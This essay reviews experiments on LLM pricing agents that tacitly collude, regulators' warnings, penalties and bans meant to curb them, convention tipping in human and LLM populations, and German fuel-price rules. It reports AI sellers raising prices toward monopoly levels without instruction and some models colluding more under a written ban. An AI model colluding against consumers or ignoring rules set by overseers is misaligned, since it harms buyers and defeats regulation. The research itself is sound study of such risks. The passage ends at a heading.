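Fish and colleagues ran pairs of GPT-4 sellers for 300 periods, 21 times under each of two instructions. Both instructions told the model to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. The "profit wording" added that it should do nothing to undermine profitability. The "undercutting wording" encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume. Neither mentioned collusion, and the sellers could communicate only through their prices.

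Prices ended above the competitive level with both wordings. With the undercutting wording, they averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, or 0.48 on the collusion index. The profit wording led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to joint profits close to the monopoly level. When the researchers repeated the profit-wording experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, prices averaged 1.79, or 0.70 on the collusion index.

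The effect of changing the wording can be hard to predict. Sellers that care less about the future should find collusion harder to sustain, so the researchers extended the undercutting wording to tell sellers that earlier profit is better than later profit. The average price hardly changed, and the sellers' plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars.

### A note inserted once

The researchers also tested the effect of changing a seller's notes from outside. They returned to saved points early in the finished runs, replaced one seller's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, deleted its insights, and let it choose its price again. The new price was 0.039 higher on average, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Replacing the plans with sentences about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. The researchers deleted the insights in both cases,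 so the deletion can't explain why the effects went in opposite directions.

Inserting a sentence into the seller's notes is a one-off intervention on its state, comparable to changing a Q-learner's value estimates. Fish and colleagues measured only the price the seller chose immediately afterwards. The seller also rewrites its notes in that period, and may keep the inserted sentence or drop it. The experiment therefore shows that notes affect prices, but not that a single note can change where the market settles.

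Their price data give a rough idea of how long a disturbance might last. With the profit wording, a seller charged about 0.048 more if its own price in the previous period was 0.10 higher than usual, and about 0.010 more if its rival's was. If both prices shifted by the same amount, about 59% of the shift would remain after one period and 7% after five. But this calculation assumes that each seller has a fixed normal price within a run, so it can't detect a permanent change.

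### A warning, a hidden penalty and a new competitor

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and tested three regulators:

- **Warning:** the sellers' instructions state that an antitrust regulator monitors the market and that persistently high prices may lead to penalties. No penalties follow.
- **Hidden penalty:** the regulator deducts expected damages from a seller's profit when prices stay high. The sellers see only the reduced profit.
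- **Random entrant:** a third seller joins the market and picks a random price between about 1.43 and 1.52 in every period.

The table gives the results over the last 50 periods, with the profit wording first and the undercutting wording second. Each combination had seven runs. Each p-value is the probability of a gap between the two wordings at least as large as the one observed if the wording made no difference.

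| Regulator | Average price | Collusion index | Runs above competitive price | p-value for price gap | p-value for profit gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.730 / 1.398 | 0.57 / −0.17 | 7 / 2 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Warning | 1.582 / 1.453 | 0.24 / −0.04 | 6 / 4 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.508 / 1.432 | 0.08 / −0.09 | 3 / 2 | 0.479 | 0.220 |
| Random entrant | 1.325 / 1.290 | −0.37 / −0.57 | 0 / 0 | 0.095 | 0.053 |

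With the profit wording, the warning more than halved the collusion index, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price. With the undercutting wording, the average price was slightly higher with the warning than without it.

The hidden penalty is the probability of detection multiplied by a stock of damages. Each period, the stock keeps 90% of its previous value and grows by 15% of the seller's new overcharge, which is its sales multiplied by the amount its price exceeds the competitive price. The probability of detection starts at 2%. It rises once the collusion index has averaged more than 0.2 over 25 periods, and also when prices jump.

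By these formulas, two sellers that stayed at the monopoly price would lose about half their profit and earn less than at the competitive price. At a steady price of 1.65, they would lose only about 7% and still earn about a fifth more than at the competitive price. Moderate collusion was still profitable, but the sellers settled at about 1.51. This may be because the penalty builds up gradually, so the profit recorded next to a price partly reflects earlier prices, which makes the history harder to learn from. Garra searched the sellers' plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear evidence that they had detected the regulator.

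The entrant, pricing in this range, lowers the competitive price for the other two sellers to about 1.39 and their joint monopoly price to about 1.56. If they had colluded to the same degree as before, they would have charged about 1.49. This change in the market can therefore account for about 60% of the fall from 1.73 to 1.33. The rest of the fall took prices below the competitive level. Either seller could have earned more there by raising its price, so the sellers had not reached an equilibrium.

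The ranking of the three regulators is tentative because it rests on a single model and seven runs per combination. With the profit wording, average prices under the warning and the hidden penalty differed by only 0.07. The gap between the two wordings is no longer statistically significant under any regulator, but it may not have disappeared, since it was still 0.13 under the warning. Unlike GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3.1 priced below the competitive level with the undercutting wording even without a regulator.

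### More sellers and less similar ones

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers instead of adding a regulator. They used a 32-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and ran each combination of sellers ten times, for up to 1,000 periods. Two patient sellers, instructed to give each period's profit 95% of the weight of the previous period's, settled 22% above the competitive price. The table shows the results of changing one of the two sellers.

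| Second seller | Price above competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Identical | 22% |
| Smaller model (14 billion parameters) | 21% |
| Cares only about current profit | 10% |
| Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| Can't see its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |

Differences in goals, information or learning method lowered prices, but a difference in model size did not. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one increased the time to settle from 195 periods to 458. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the larger model kept its price fairly steady and the smaller one gradually learned to follow it. A regulator who wanted to encourage variety would therefore have to check more than whether firms use different models. Different instructions aren't always enough either. When Fish and colleagues paired a seller using the profit wording with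 one using the undercutting wording, both still charged more than the competitive price.

Unequal data had its effect because the seller that couldn't see its rival's prices didn't respond to them. In one run, that seller kept its price at 1.60. Its rival tried a higher price, got no response, and began to undercut it at about 1.55.

Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of identical patient sellers, and report that with five sellers, prices ended only 3% above the competitive price. But they measure every result against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers join the market, so the last two columns below show the comparison recalculated using the market's demand formula.

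| Sellers | Final price | Above the two-seller benchmark | Competitive price for this number | Above that price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

Five sellers still priced well above the competitive level, and 1.51 is only the average of the lowest prices at the end of each run. Three sellers charged the full monopoly price, which is 2.00 for three sellers in this market. Because 2.00 is a round number, it may have been easier to agree on without communicating. Adding a competitor can therefore fail to lower prices, and in this experiment prices were higher after the third seller was added. Garra's entrant, by contrast, picked low prices at random and couldn't join in the collusion.

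### Instructions and public sanctions

In a further test, Keppo and colleagues told sellers using GPT-5-mini not to collude, without explaining how. The average price of two patient sellers fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it. That price, about 1.04, was barely above their unit cost of 1 and earned them about a tenth of the competitive profit. The test had only five runs per combination. A firm would also have little reason to add such an instruction, and a regulator would find it hard to check whether it had.

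A written ban had much less effect in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). Two firms each decided how much of two products to make and could collude by specialising in one product each. The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4 in 90 runs for each set of rules, spread over six combinations of models.

| Rules | Average collusion score | Runs with severe collusion |
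| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.1 | 50% |
| Written ban | 3.0 | 44% |
| Public sanctions | 1.8 | 6% |

The average score for GPT-5 Mini, whose prices had collapsed in the other study, rose from 2.9 without rules to 3.6 with the written ban. Perhaps a ban on collusion is easier to apply to a single price, which a seller can lower, than to the quantities of two products. Whatever the reason, an instruction that works in one market may not work in another, even for the same model.

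Under the public sanctions, a program checks market data in every round for signs of collusion, such as persistent specialisation. The published penalties escalate from a warning to fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of the round's profit, and finally to temporary suspension. Every firm can read its own status and its rival's. Warnings expire, and firms can reduce their fines by competing for two rounds in a row.

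Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the effect as deterrence. Collusion doesn't pay if the probability of a sanction, multiplied by its cost, is at least as large as the extra profit from colluding. The deterrent disappears when enforcement ends, but firms might keep competing because competition is an equilibrium in this market even without sanctions. The experiment can't show whether they would, because the system stays in force until the end. The system also intervened often, issuing 427 fines over the 90 runs and at least one warning, fine or other measure in 81 of them.

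### When the rule is withdrawn

Garra's regulators and the instruction not to collude also stayed in place throughout. These studies therefore measure the effects of rules while they are in force and don't test equilibrium selection. The rules applied from the beginning, so the studies show how well such rules prevent collusion but not how well they break up existing collusion.

*Sticky Collusion* (2026) uses a design that could answer both questions. The researchers run a market, save it, and continue it from the same point under different conditions. In a pilot with the language model GPT-6-Luna, three of five pairs of sellers reached stable collusion within 30 periods, with both prices at least halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price and at most 20% above the monopoly price. The researchers then continued each of these three markets for ten periods in three versions. Across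 the three markets, prices were in that range in all 30 periods when the sellers stayed the same, in 9 of 30 when a fresh seller replaced one of them, and in 1 of 30 when fresh sellers replaced both.

However, replacing sellers did not make these markets competitive. The new sellers started near the price ceiling given in their instructions, which was above the monopoly price, so prices rose, whereas they fell among re-matched Q-learners. Ten periods are too few to show where the new pairs of language models would have settled.

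A second pilot in *Sticky Collusion* tests whether collusion outlasts pressure to collude. Five buyers and five sellers trade in an auction where both sides make offers. The sellers can chat with one another, and a simulated chief executive presses them for higher margins. After 20 rounds, each session continues in four versions. The pressure stays in the first, ends silently in the second, and ends with an announcement in the third. In the fourth, the pressure ends and the sellers' memory and chat are erased. An experiment that withdraws a measure against collusion, such as a penalty or a system of sanctions, is still missing.

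Garra's market would be a good place to run this experiment. Some pairs of sellers would start under the hidden penalty, and others would face it only after their prices had risen. Once prices had settled, the researchers would save each market's state and continue from it twice, once with the penalty and once without. They would also run markets that never had a penalty.

The markets would have to continue for well over 100 periods after the penalty is withdrawn, because the sellers can see their profits from the last 100 periods. Until the profits that the penalty reduced drop out of that record, the sellers might keep prices low only because their information is out of date. Their notes could preserve the same lessons for even longer. Erasing the notes in some markets would show how much of the effect depends on them.

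Low prices might also persist because the sellers change them slowly. In Garra's unregulated runs with the profit wording, about 99.6% of a shift in both prices would remain after one period, compared with 59% for GPT-4. At that rate, half the shift would remain after about 170 periods. The estimate is imprecise, and if the true figure were 95%, half the shift would disappear within 14 periods. Instead of waiting for prices to drift back, researchers could make one seller charge higher prices for a while in a saved copy of the market. If that seller earned more, even after its rival had responded, the low prices were not an equilibrium.

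## Coordination experiments with people and with language models

Two studies have run the withdrawal experiment with people, though it is still missing for language-model sellers. Both used the minimum-effort game, in which each group member chooses how hard to work and everyone's pay depends on the lowest effort in the group. An assembly line works like this if its slowest worker sets the pace. Every effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, because a member who works harder than the rest bears the cost without raising output, and one who works less hard lowers everyone's pay, including their own.

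*A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2004) describes earlier experiments in which large groups ended up at the worst of these equilibria. In one from 1990, with seven groups of 14 to 16 people, at least one person in every group was choosing the lowest possible effort by the tenth round. Pairs almost always reached the highest effort.

### A temporary bonus

Brandts and Cooper put people in groups of four, as employees of an imaginary firm. In each round, everyone chose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours and earned

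200 − 5 × own hours + B × lowest hours in the group

in a laboratory currency worth a fifth of a cent per unit. B is the bonus. At a bonus of 6, four people who all choose 40 hours earn 240 each, and four who all choose 0 earn 200. Someone who chooses 40 while a colleague chooses 0 earns nothing.

A worker who starts from zero effort gains on average from working more only if the probability that all three colleagues do the same is above 5/B, where B is the bonus. That threshold is 83% at a bonus of 6 and 36% at a bonus of 14. If the colleagues decide independently, each must be at least 94% likely to work more at the lower bonus and 71% at the higher one.

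After ten rounds at a bonus of 6, 45 of the 58 groups had a lowest effort of zero. The researchers then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 in 48 groups and left it at 6 in the other ten. Of the 38 groups that were at zero when their bonus was raised, 27 (71%) were above zero ten rounds later, and in 15 of them all four members were choosing 40 hours. In the ten groups without a raise, the average lowest effort did not change, so a pause and an announcement alone did not increase it.

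Larger bonuses did not work better. All four members reached 40 hours in 8 of the 14 stuck groups with a bonus of 8 or 10, but in only 7 of the 24 with a bonus of 14.

The theory in the first section would not have predicted this recovery. Even at a bonus of 14, someone who works more while the others stay at zero loses money, so zero effort is still an equilibrium. In the A/B game, a payment too small to make a lone agent switch had no effect on a population where every agent played B. Brandts and Cooper tried several standard models of how people learn in games, and none reproduced the strong response to the raise.

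They suggest that the raise worked mainly as a signal. Everyone saw it at the same moment and could expect the others to try something new. Nearly everyone increased their effort in the next round, whatever the size of the raise. Groups in which more people increased their effort by a large amount tended to do better later, though this relationship narrowly missed statistical significance.

### After the cut

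After ten rounds at a bonus of 14, the researchers cut the bonus to 10 in nine groups and back to 6 in ten groups. The average lowest effort rose after the smaller cut and fell sharply after the larger one, though not to its original level.

Eight of the ten groups with the full cut had been above zero beforehand. In two of them, all four members stayed at 40 hours. In the other six, at least one person immediately reduced their effort. Of these six, two recovered because the remaining members kept working hard, and four fell to a lower level because others reduced their effort too.

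Half of the improved groups therefore kept their gains under the same bonus that had earlier left most groups stuck. This is hysteresis, at least over ten rounds. The published version, Brandts and Cooper (2006), concludes that reducing the incentive has little effect once a group has coordinated. The 2004 results support this conclusion for the partial cut, but less well for the full cut.

In *Solving coordination failure with “all-or-none” group-level incentives*, Hamman, Rick and Weber (2007) let groups get stuck in the minimum-effort game, then introduced a flat reward or penalty that depended on whether the group reached a target. They tried substantial and token amounts, and targets that could be met only by the best equilibrium or by several outcomes. Every kind of incentive improved coordination while it was in force. Once it ended, most of the gains disappeared, and groups tended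 to return to the inefficient outcome.

High effort was still an equilibrium after the incentive ended in both studies, so payoffs alone can't explain the difference, but expectations might. If people expect more effort from each other because of a raise, they can come to expect less when it is removed. Brandts and Cooper also showed participants every group member's effort, so participants could see that some colleagues were still trying. In related work, Brandts and Cooper found that groups recovered much less often when participants saw only the lowest effort.

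A manager who wants to end a bonus might therefore do better to reduce it in steps and keep everyone's effort visible. Neither study tested a gradual return to the original bonus.

### A committed minority

An outsider can also leave the payoffs alone and add group members who always choose the new action. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that did this in ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. In each round, participants met in random pairs and each typed a name for a face on the screen. Both gained ten cents if the names matched and lost ten cents if they didn't.

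Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the researchers began to use a different one. In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25% of the group and failed to change the name each time. On average, 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, confederates made up between 25% and 31% of the group, and between 72% and 100% of the other participants adopted the new name. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

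The two names paid equally well, so a participant who knew which name everyone was using would have switched only when more than half the group used the new one. A quarter of the group was enough because people judged from limited experience. In the researchers' model, each person uses the name most common in their last 12 or so encounters, a rule that predicted about 80% of participants' choices.

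When a quarter of the group uses the new name, a person hears it in more than half of 12 random encounters about 1.4% of the time, and in exactly half another 4%. A few people therefore switch by chance, which makes the new name more common in everyone else's encounters. In a large population, this process continues until everyone has switched if the committed minority is above about 24%, and stalls if it is below.

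The same rule applies to the A/B game, where an agent that remembers 12 encounters prefers A if its partners played A in at least eight of them. The table compares the share needed when agents know exactly what everyone is doing with the committed share needed when they rely on memory.

| Change in a large population | Agents know current play | Agents remember 12 encounters |
| --- | --- | --- |
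| From one name to an equally good one | 50% | 24% |
| From all-B to all-A | 60% | 38% |
| From all-A to all-B | 40% | 14% |

Limited memory makes both equilibria of the A/B game easier to overturn, but the better one is still much more fragile. Centola and colleagues calculate in their supplementary materials that the threshold rises from slightly above 10% when people remember four encounters to 40% when they remember 100. A threshold of a quarter is therefore not a general law of social change, as they stress.

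The confederates kept using their name until the end of every session, so the experiment did not test whether the change would have lasted without them. In the model, the change would last as long as more than half of the other participants had switched before the confederates left.

### Populations of language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a similar game with language models. Two agents at a time chose a name from a list, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. Each agent saw only its last few rounds, usually five. Populations of 24 agents choosing from ten names converged on a single name, as did larger populations of up to 200.

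The models also developed collective preferences. When the only options were the letters Q and M, agents with no history chose each about equally often. But two of the four models settled on M in all 40 runs, and the other two did so in 36 and 26 runs.

The researchers then started populations with everyone using one letter and added agents committed to the other.

| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to replace M with Q | Committed agents needed to replace Q with M |
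| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The rule that fits human participants would give a threshold of about 17%, or four agents out of 24, when agents remember five rounds, whichever letter came first. The measured thresholds range from zero to 16 agents and depend mostly on the direction of the change. This comes from how each model reacts to particular histories, not from the payoffs, which are the same for both letters.

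Llama 3.1 is the extreme case. If every agent uses Q, none gains by switching alone, so universal use of Q is an equilibrium. But the agents drift to M even when nobody pushes them, so it is not a rest point. The payoffs of a game are therefore not enough to predict which equilibria a population of language models can sustain.

### When the committed agents leave

Flint Ashery and colleagues kept the committed agents in place, but another of their tests suggests what would happen if they were removed. They filled every agent's memory with one letter and ran the population without committed agents. Every convention survived except Q among the Llama 3.1 agents. An agent remembers only its recent rounds, so a population that has fully switched is in the same position as one that starts with the new convention, and the change should usually last. Ten committed agents could impose Q on a Llama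 3.1 population, but only for as long as they stayed.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, studied the withdrawal of a committed minority more directly. They used the responses of four newer language models to build a mathematical model of very large populations, and found that the minority is often no longer needed once enough of the others have moved toward its convention.

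Ending a temporary intervention too early is risky when a third convention is available. In 3% to 13% of cases, the population settled on the third convention, which nobody had promoted, instead of returning to its original one.

A third convention can also help a committed group move a population to a target convention. In one example, the group had to make up 17% of the population to move it there directly. A group of 14% succeeded by first promoting a different convention, which unsettled the old one, and then switching to the target. The population stayed with the old convention if the group switched too early, and settled on the intermediate one if the group switched too late. A third convention could help in this way for fewer than one in five transitions.

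The study also confirms that the share of agents needed to change a convention depends on the direction of the change. In populations of a DeepSeek model, a group making up 3% of the population could replace one word for an emotion with another, while the reverse change took a group of more than 63%.

### Do the models recognise the game?

The training data of language models may include descriptions of naming games, or of the experiment with people. To make the models less likely to draw on this material, Flint Ashery and colleagues rewrote the instructions in two other styles and replaced the letters with random strings of six characters. Populations of Llama 3 still formed conventions and favoured particular names. The researchers add that no name is correct in this game, so a model has no correct answer to reproduce from its training data.

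These checks make it unlikely that the models were recalling specific names. But a model could still recognise a coordination game from its payoffs, however the game is worded, and imitate behaviour described in its training data. The checks also covered only how conventions form, not how many committed agents it takes to overturn them.

Recognition matters most if the models stand in for people. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes social simulation with language models as still unreliable because the models' behaviour is inconsistent and biased. Recognition matters less for Flint Ashery and colleagues, who aim to learn about AI agents rather than people, because deployed agents would have the same training.

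The wording of the task may be a bigger problem, because the instructions describe 100 rounds with a single "Player 2" although the partner changes. An agent that remembers a mixture of names may conclude that it has one erratic partner, and it might respond differently if it knew it was in a large population.

### From small groups to large populations

The experiment gives only a rough estimate of the threshold, because one person in a group of 24 is about 4% of the group, and none of the ten human groups had a minority between 21% and 25%. Participants also had ten cents at stake in each round and no attachment to the name they were using. Centola and colleagues expect more resistance where people care about the established behaviour.

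Results from groups of four are even harder to extend to larger groups. In a minimum-effort group of 15 with a bonus of 14, extra effort would be worthwhile only if each colleague were at least 93% likely to join in. That threshold is almost the same as in a group of four with a bonus of 6, where most groups got stuck at low effort.

Group size also affects how long a good outcome lasts, but the direction depends on the game. A large population in which everyone plays A is more stable than a small one, because many agents must err at once to upset it. In the minimum-effort game, a larger group is less stable, because one person can lower everyone's pay. If each member independently slips in 1% of rounds, a group of four gets through 96% of rounds without a slip, but a group of 100 gets through only 37%.

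Simulations with language models can reach much larger populations, though they don't query the model for every choice. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated populations of up to 100,000 agents using an earlier study's data on how four models respond to each possible history. In their tests of committed minorities, 10,000 agents interacted only with their neighbours in a network.

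On the most unequal network, where a few agents had far more connections than the rest, the median threshold was 16% when the researchers placed the committed agents at random, 3% when they chose the best-connected agents, and 35% when they chose the least connected. For most of the models, populations on networks were easier to tip than fully mixed populations, in which any agent could meet any other. A threshold measured in a small, fully mixed group could therefore make a convention look safer than it would be in a real network of agents.

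## Field evidence from fuel and rental prices

Researchers cannot rerun a real market without the intervention. Petrol is one of the few products for which they can come close, because it hardly varies between stations and several governments publish every station's prices. Since 2013, German stations have had to report each price change to the competition authority in real time. Drivers can use the data to find cheap fuel, but every station can also see what its rivals are charging.

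### Pricing software at German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied what happened after pricing software became widely available to German fuel stations in 2017. The software's suppliers say it learns from past sales and usually sets prices without human approval. No public record shows which stations bought it, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices.

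In a summary of the work, Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, list four signs of adoption: how often a station changes its price in a day, how fast it reacts to rivals, how strongly its prices respond to crude oil prices, and how strongly they respond to local weather. For each sign, a statistical test finds the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. A station counts as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two signs fall within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this condition, most of them in the summer of 2017.

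Stations with better managers might both buy the software and earn more even without it. To avoid this bias, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a brand's headquarters often helps its stations pay for new technology. Using these predictions, they estimated that adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its retail price and the wholesale price, by about 15%.

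The effect depended on the competition. An earlier version of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), treats each postcode as a market and gives these results:

| Stations in the postcode | Stations using the software | Change in average margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | One | Not significant |
| Two | One | None |
| Two | Both | Up 3.2 cents a litre (38%) |

The published version finds the same pattern in markets with two or three stations, where margins rose by almost 40%, but only if every station adopted. The size of the increase is less certain than the pattern. A 2020 draft reported a 28% increase in two-station markets, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) repeats that figure. The 2021 version used three signs of adoption instead of four and counted 30% of stations as adopters.

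If the software only predicted demand better, a station with no local rivals should have gained too. The timing also suggests learning. In the 2021 version, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted, much as simulated sellers need long training before their prices settle. After both had adopted, a station was more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow an increase. Reaction speed is one of the signs used to identify adopters, so part of this result follows from the method, but the difference between cuts and increases does not.

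Changes in the oil price or in national demand can't explain the result, because they would also have affected markets where no station adopted pricing software. A local change that coincided with adoption, such as a nearby station closing, could explain it. The researchers couldn't see which software each station used. If rivals bought the same product, its supplier may have coordinated their prices without separate programs having to learn to do so.

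The study can't show whether margins would stay high without the software, because the stations kept using it. Margins did not rise in two-station markets where only one station had adopted it, but they might stay high if both stations adopted it and one later stopped. The rival's program would already have learned to match price cuts, and the manager of the station that stopped would have seen how much high prices earn.

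### One price increase a day

The German government intervened directly in 2026, after the Iran war pushed up fuel prices. Since 1 April, stations have been allowed to raise prices only once a day, at noon, though they can cut them at any time. The law's stated purpose is to make prices more transparent and reduce short-term spikes.

German fuel prices used to move in Edgeworth cycles, in which stations raise prices sharply and then undercut each other step by step until someone raises them again. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports that before the rule, stations went through seven or eight cycles a day and changed prices more than 20 times. Afterwards prices jumped once a day, just after noon, so most stations evidently complied. Many independent stations reported deviations and practical problems, according to Express' *Wirkt preistreibend*,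 and about two thirds of those in a trade association's survey wanted the rule abolished.

The government's first evaluation, summarised in Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*, found only six or seven price changes a day and steadier prices over the day, but apparently no cheaper fuel. In June, the motoring club ADAC had complained that price jumps were larger than ever (ntv, *12-Uhr-Regel treibt Spritpreisdifferenz auf Rekordniveau*, 2026). Both can be true, because a day with fewer price changes can still include a very large one.

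Jung and colleagues estimated the rule's effect by comparing margins at about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before the rule and the two weeks after it. Petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, which adds 6 to 7 cents to the pump price with value-added tax. The increase peaked at about 8 cents in the first week and then settled slightly below 6. Diesel margins had swung by up to 20 cents before the rule, so the researchers could not detect an effect on them.

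Margins rose most at small and independent stations, which are now calling for the rule to be abolished. Large brands raised theirs by about 0.8 cents less. Relative to midnight, the rule lowered petrol margins by about 5 cents at 7 a.m. and raised them by about 4 cents at noon. Because the average margin rose by almost 6 cents, even drivers who filled up at the cheapest hour probably paid no less than they would have without the rule.

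The rule applied to every station at once, so the study has no control group. The researchers assumed that margins would otherwise have continued on their earlier path, which is a strong assumption during an oil crisis. They allowed for Easter, which fell in the first week. But they compared retail prices with a three-day average of wholesale prices, and stations often take longer than that to pass on a fall in costs. If wholesale petrol prices fell in early April, some of the extra margin could have come from this delay rather than from the rule.

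*Tankstellenpreise in Deutschland im europäischen Vergleich* (2026), a study by the consultancy Frontier Economics published by the fuel industry association en2x, gives a less alarming picture. It found that prices had not risen systematically more in Germany than in the comparison countries during the crisis, and it found no sign that price rules had helped customers. The industry has an interest in both conclusions, but the first is evidence against a large and lasting increase in margins.

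### Why the rule did not flatten prices

Before the rule took effect, Siemroth (2026), in *The Optimal Reset-Hour of a Once-Daily Petrol Price Increase Limit*, used a simple model to predict how stations would respond. Some drivers compare prices and others buy wherever they are. If a share λ of drivers compare prices in a given hour, stations free to change their prices charge

c + τ/λ

where c is the cost of a litre and τ measures how inconvenient it is to drive to another station. On weekdays in February 2026, petrol averaged 178.1 cents at 7 p.m. and 187.9 cents at 7 a.m. Siemroth assumes a cost of 150 cents and that every driver compares prices at 7 p.m. This makes τ about 28 cents, and the morning price then implies that 74% of drivers compare prices at 7 a.m.

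Under a once-a-day limit, a station that cuts its price in the evening must keep the low price the next morning, when commuters would have paid more. In the model, stations do best to charge one price all day if the permitted hour is 11 a.m., and this gives the lowest average price of any permitted hour. The government chose noon, an hour later.

Prices jumped at noon and fell until the next morning instead of becoming flat. The hour that used to be the most expensive became one of the cheapest. In Siemroth's model, stations respond only to the mix of drivers in each hour, whereas real stations kept undercutting each other. The rule seems to have stretched the old cycle from a few hours to a whole day without moving stations to a different kind of pricing.

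There are also theoretical reasons why average prices might rise. A station can't reverse a price cut until the next noon, so it has a reason to start high and wait before cutting. Denter (2026), in *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation*, shows that the expected average price under such a rule can be the same as before or higher. The rule also makes all stations raise their prices at the same moment, and simultaneous updates allowed some of the simulated sellers that Conjeaud and colleagues studied to reach high prices.

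All of this evidence comes from while the rule was in force. The upper house of parliament took up a proposal to abolish the rule in September 2026, as ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) reports, but the rule still applied in early December. Abolishing it would show whether stations can sustain a single daily price cycle without the law. If they kept raising prices together at noon, the law would have selected a pattern that they could sustain on their own, whereas a return to seven or eight cycles a day would mean that the single cycle was a direct effect of the law.

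### A tax cut that ended

Germany also had a temporary cut in fuel tax, which ended on 30 June 2026. A tax cut lowers the cost of every litre but, unlike the noon rule, does not affect when stations can change their prices, so there is no obvious reason for it to move them to a new equilibrium. Prices should rise again when the full tax returns.

A temporary tax cut could have a lasting effect on prices if stations passed on the cut and its removal differently. Suppose a cut of 17 cents lowers pump prices by only 12 cents, and its end raises them by the full 17. Drivers then pay 5 cents more than before the cut, and stations or their suppliers keep the difference. Rhein-Zeitung's *Ifo* (2026) reports that the first of these steps happened with diesel, whose price fell by clearly less than the tax, according to the economic research institute ifo.

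The second half is harder to establish because so much else changed at the same time. Pump prices were already rising in the last days of the tax cut, but according to Greenpeace's *Übergewinne im Juli*, crude oil was back at its February level of just over 70 dollars a barrel in the first week of July. Then, on 7 July, Iranian forces attacked several tankers, the United States reimposed oil sanctions, and tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz stopped. The noon rule also complicates the timing, because stations could not add the tax back until noon on 1 July.

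Comparing July prices with those in April therefore can't show whether the tax cut caused margins to stay higher. A better test would compare German margins over several months with those in countries that had no tax cut. The relief for drivers did not last. The government later introduced another rebate, worth 17 cents a litre, and Bukold (2026), in *Kabinettsbeschluss*, expects prices to rise again when it expires around the turn of the year.

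A price cap is due to follow, which the cabinet approved on 2 December 2026 but parliament has yet to vote on. Each working day, the authority would set a maximum price by adding a fixed margin (15.3 cents a litre for standard petrol) and value-added tax to the average wholesale price of the past seven days. In an interview with Koch (2026, *Spritpreisdeckel verabschiedet*), the economist Ralf Dewenter points out that the state pays for a tax cut, whereas a cap can make companies give up part of their profit.

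Bukold expects the cap to limit the noon jump on many days, but also expects stations to respond by cutting prices more slowly in the afternoon. The direct benefit may be small. The research institute RWI calculated in *Geplanter Spritpreisdeckel würde vor allem tägliche Preisspitzen begrenzen* (2026) that a looser November draft of the cap would have saved an average driver about two to five euros a year.

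The cap would expire on 31 March 2027 unless the government extends it. Because its formula tracks wholesale costs, its end would be easier to study than the end of the tax cut. Researchers could check whether stations treat the published maximum as the normal price at noon and keep close to the same margin after the cap ends.

### Older rules in Austria and Western Australia

Austria has allowed only one price increase a day since 2011, also at noon. Economists still disagree about whether this lowered prices, and even about what a single study found. Siemroth cites a 2021 paper by Maike Becker and co-authors as evidence of a substantial short-run fall, while Jung and colleagues cite it as showing no clear effect on average prices.

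Siemroth also describes a 2017 study which concluded that the Austrian rule lowered prices, and a 2025 study which suggests that greater price transparency may have partly offset the reduction over time. If so, stations adapted to the rule while it was still in force, and an intervention can lose some of its effect even if it stays in place.

Austria publishes only the prices of the cheaper half of stations, while Germany publishes every station's prices. An Austrian station that charges too much therefore disappears from the list that drivers see. Evidence that the Austrian rule lowered prices may reflect competition for a place on that list, which the German rule does not create.

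Western Australia's rule is stricter. Since 2001, stations there have had to submit their prices a day in advance and keep them unchanged for 24 hours, so they can't even cut them during the day. The 2017 study in Siemroth's review found weaker effects there than in Austria.

### How one retailer changed the pattern in Perth

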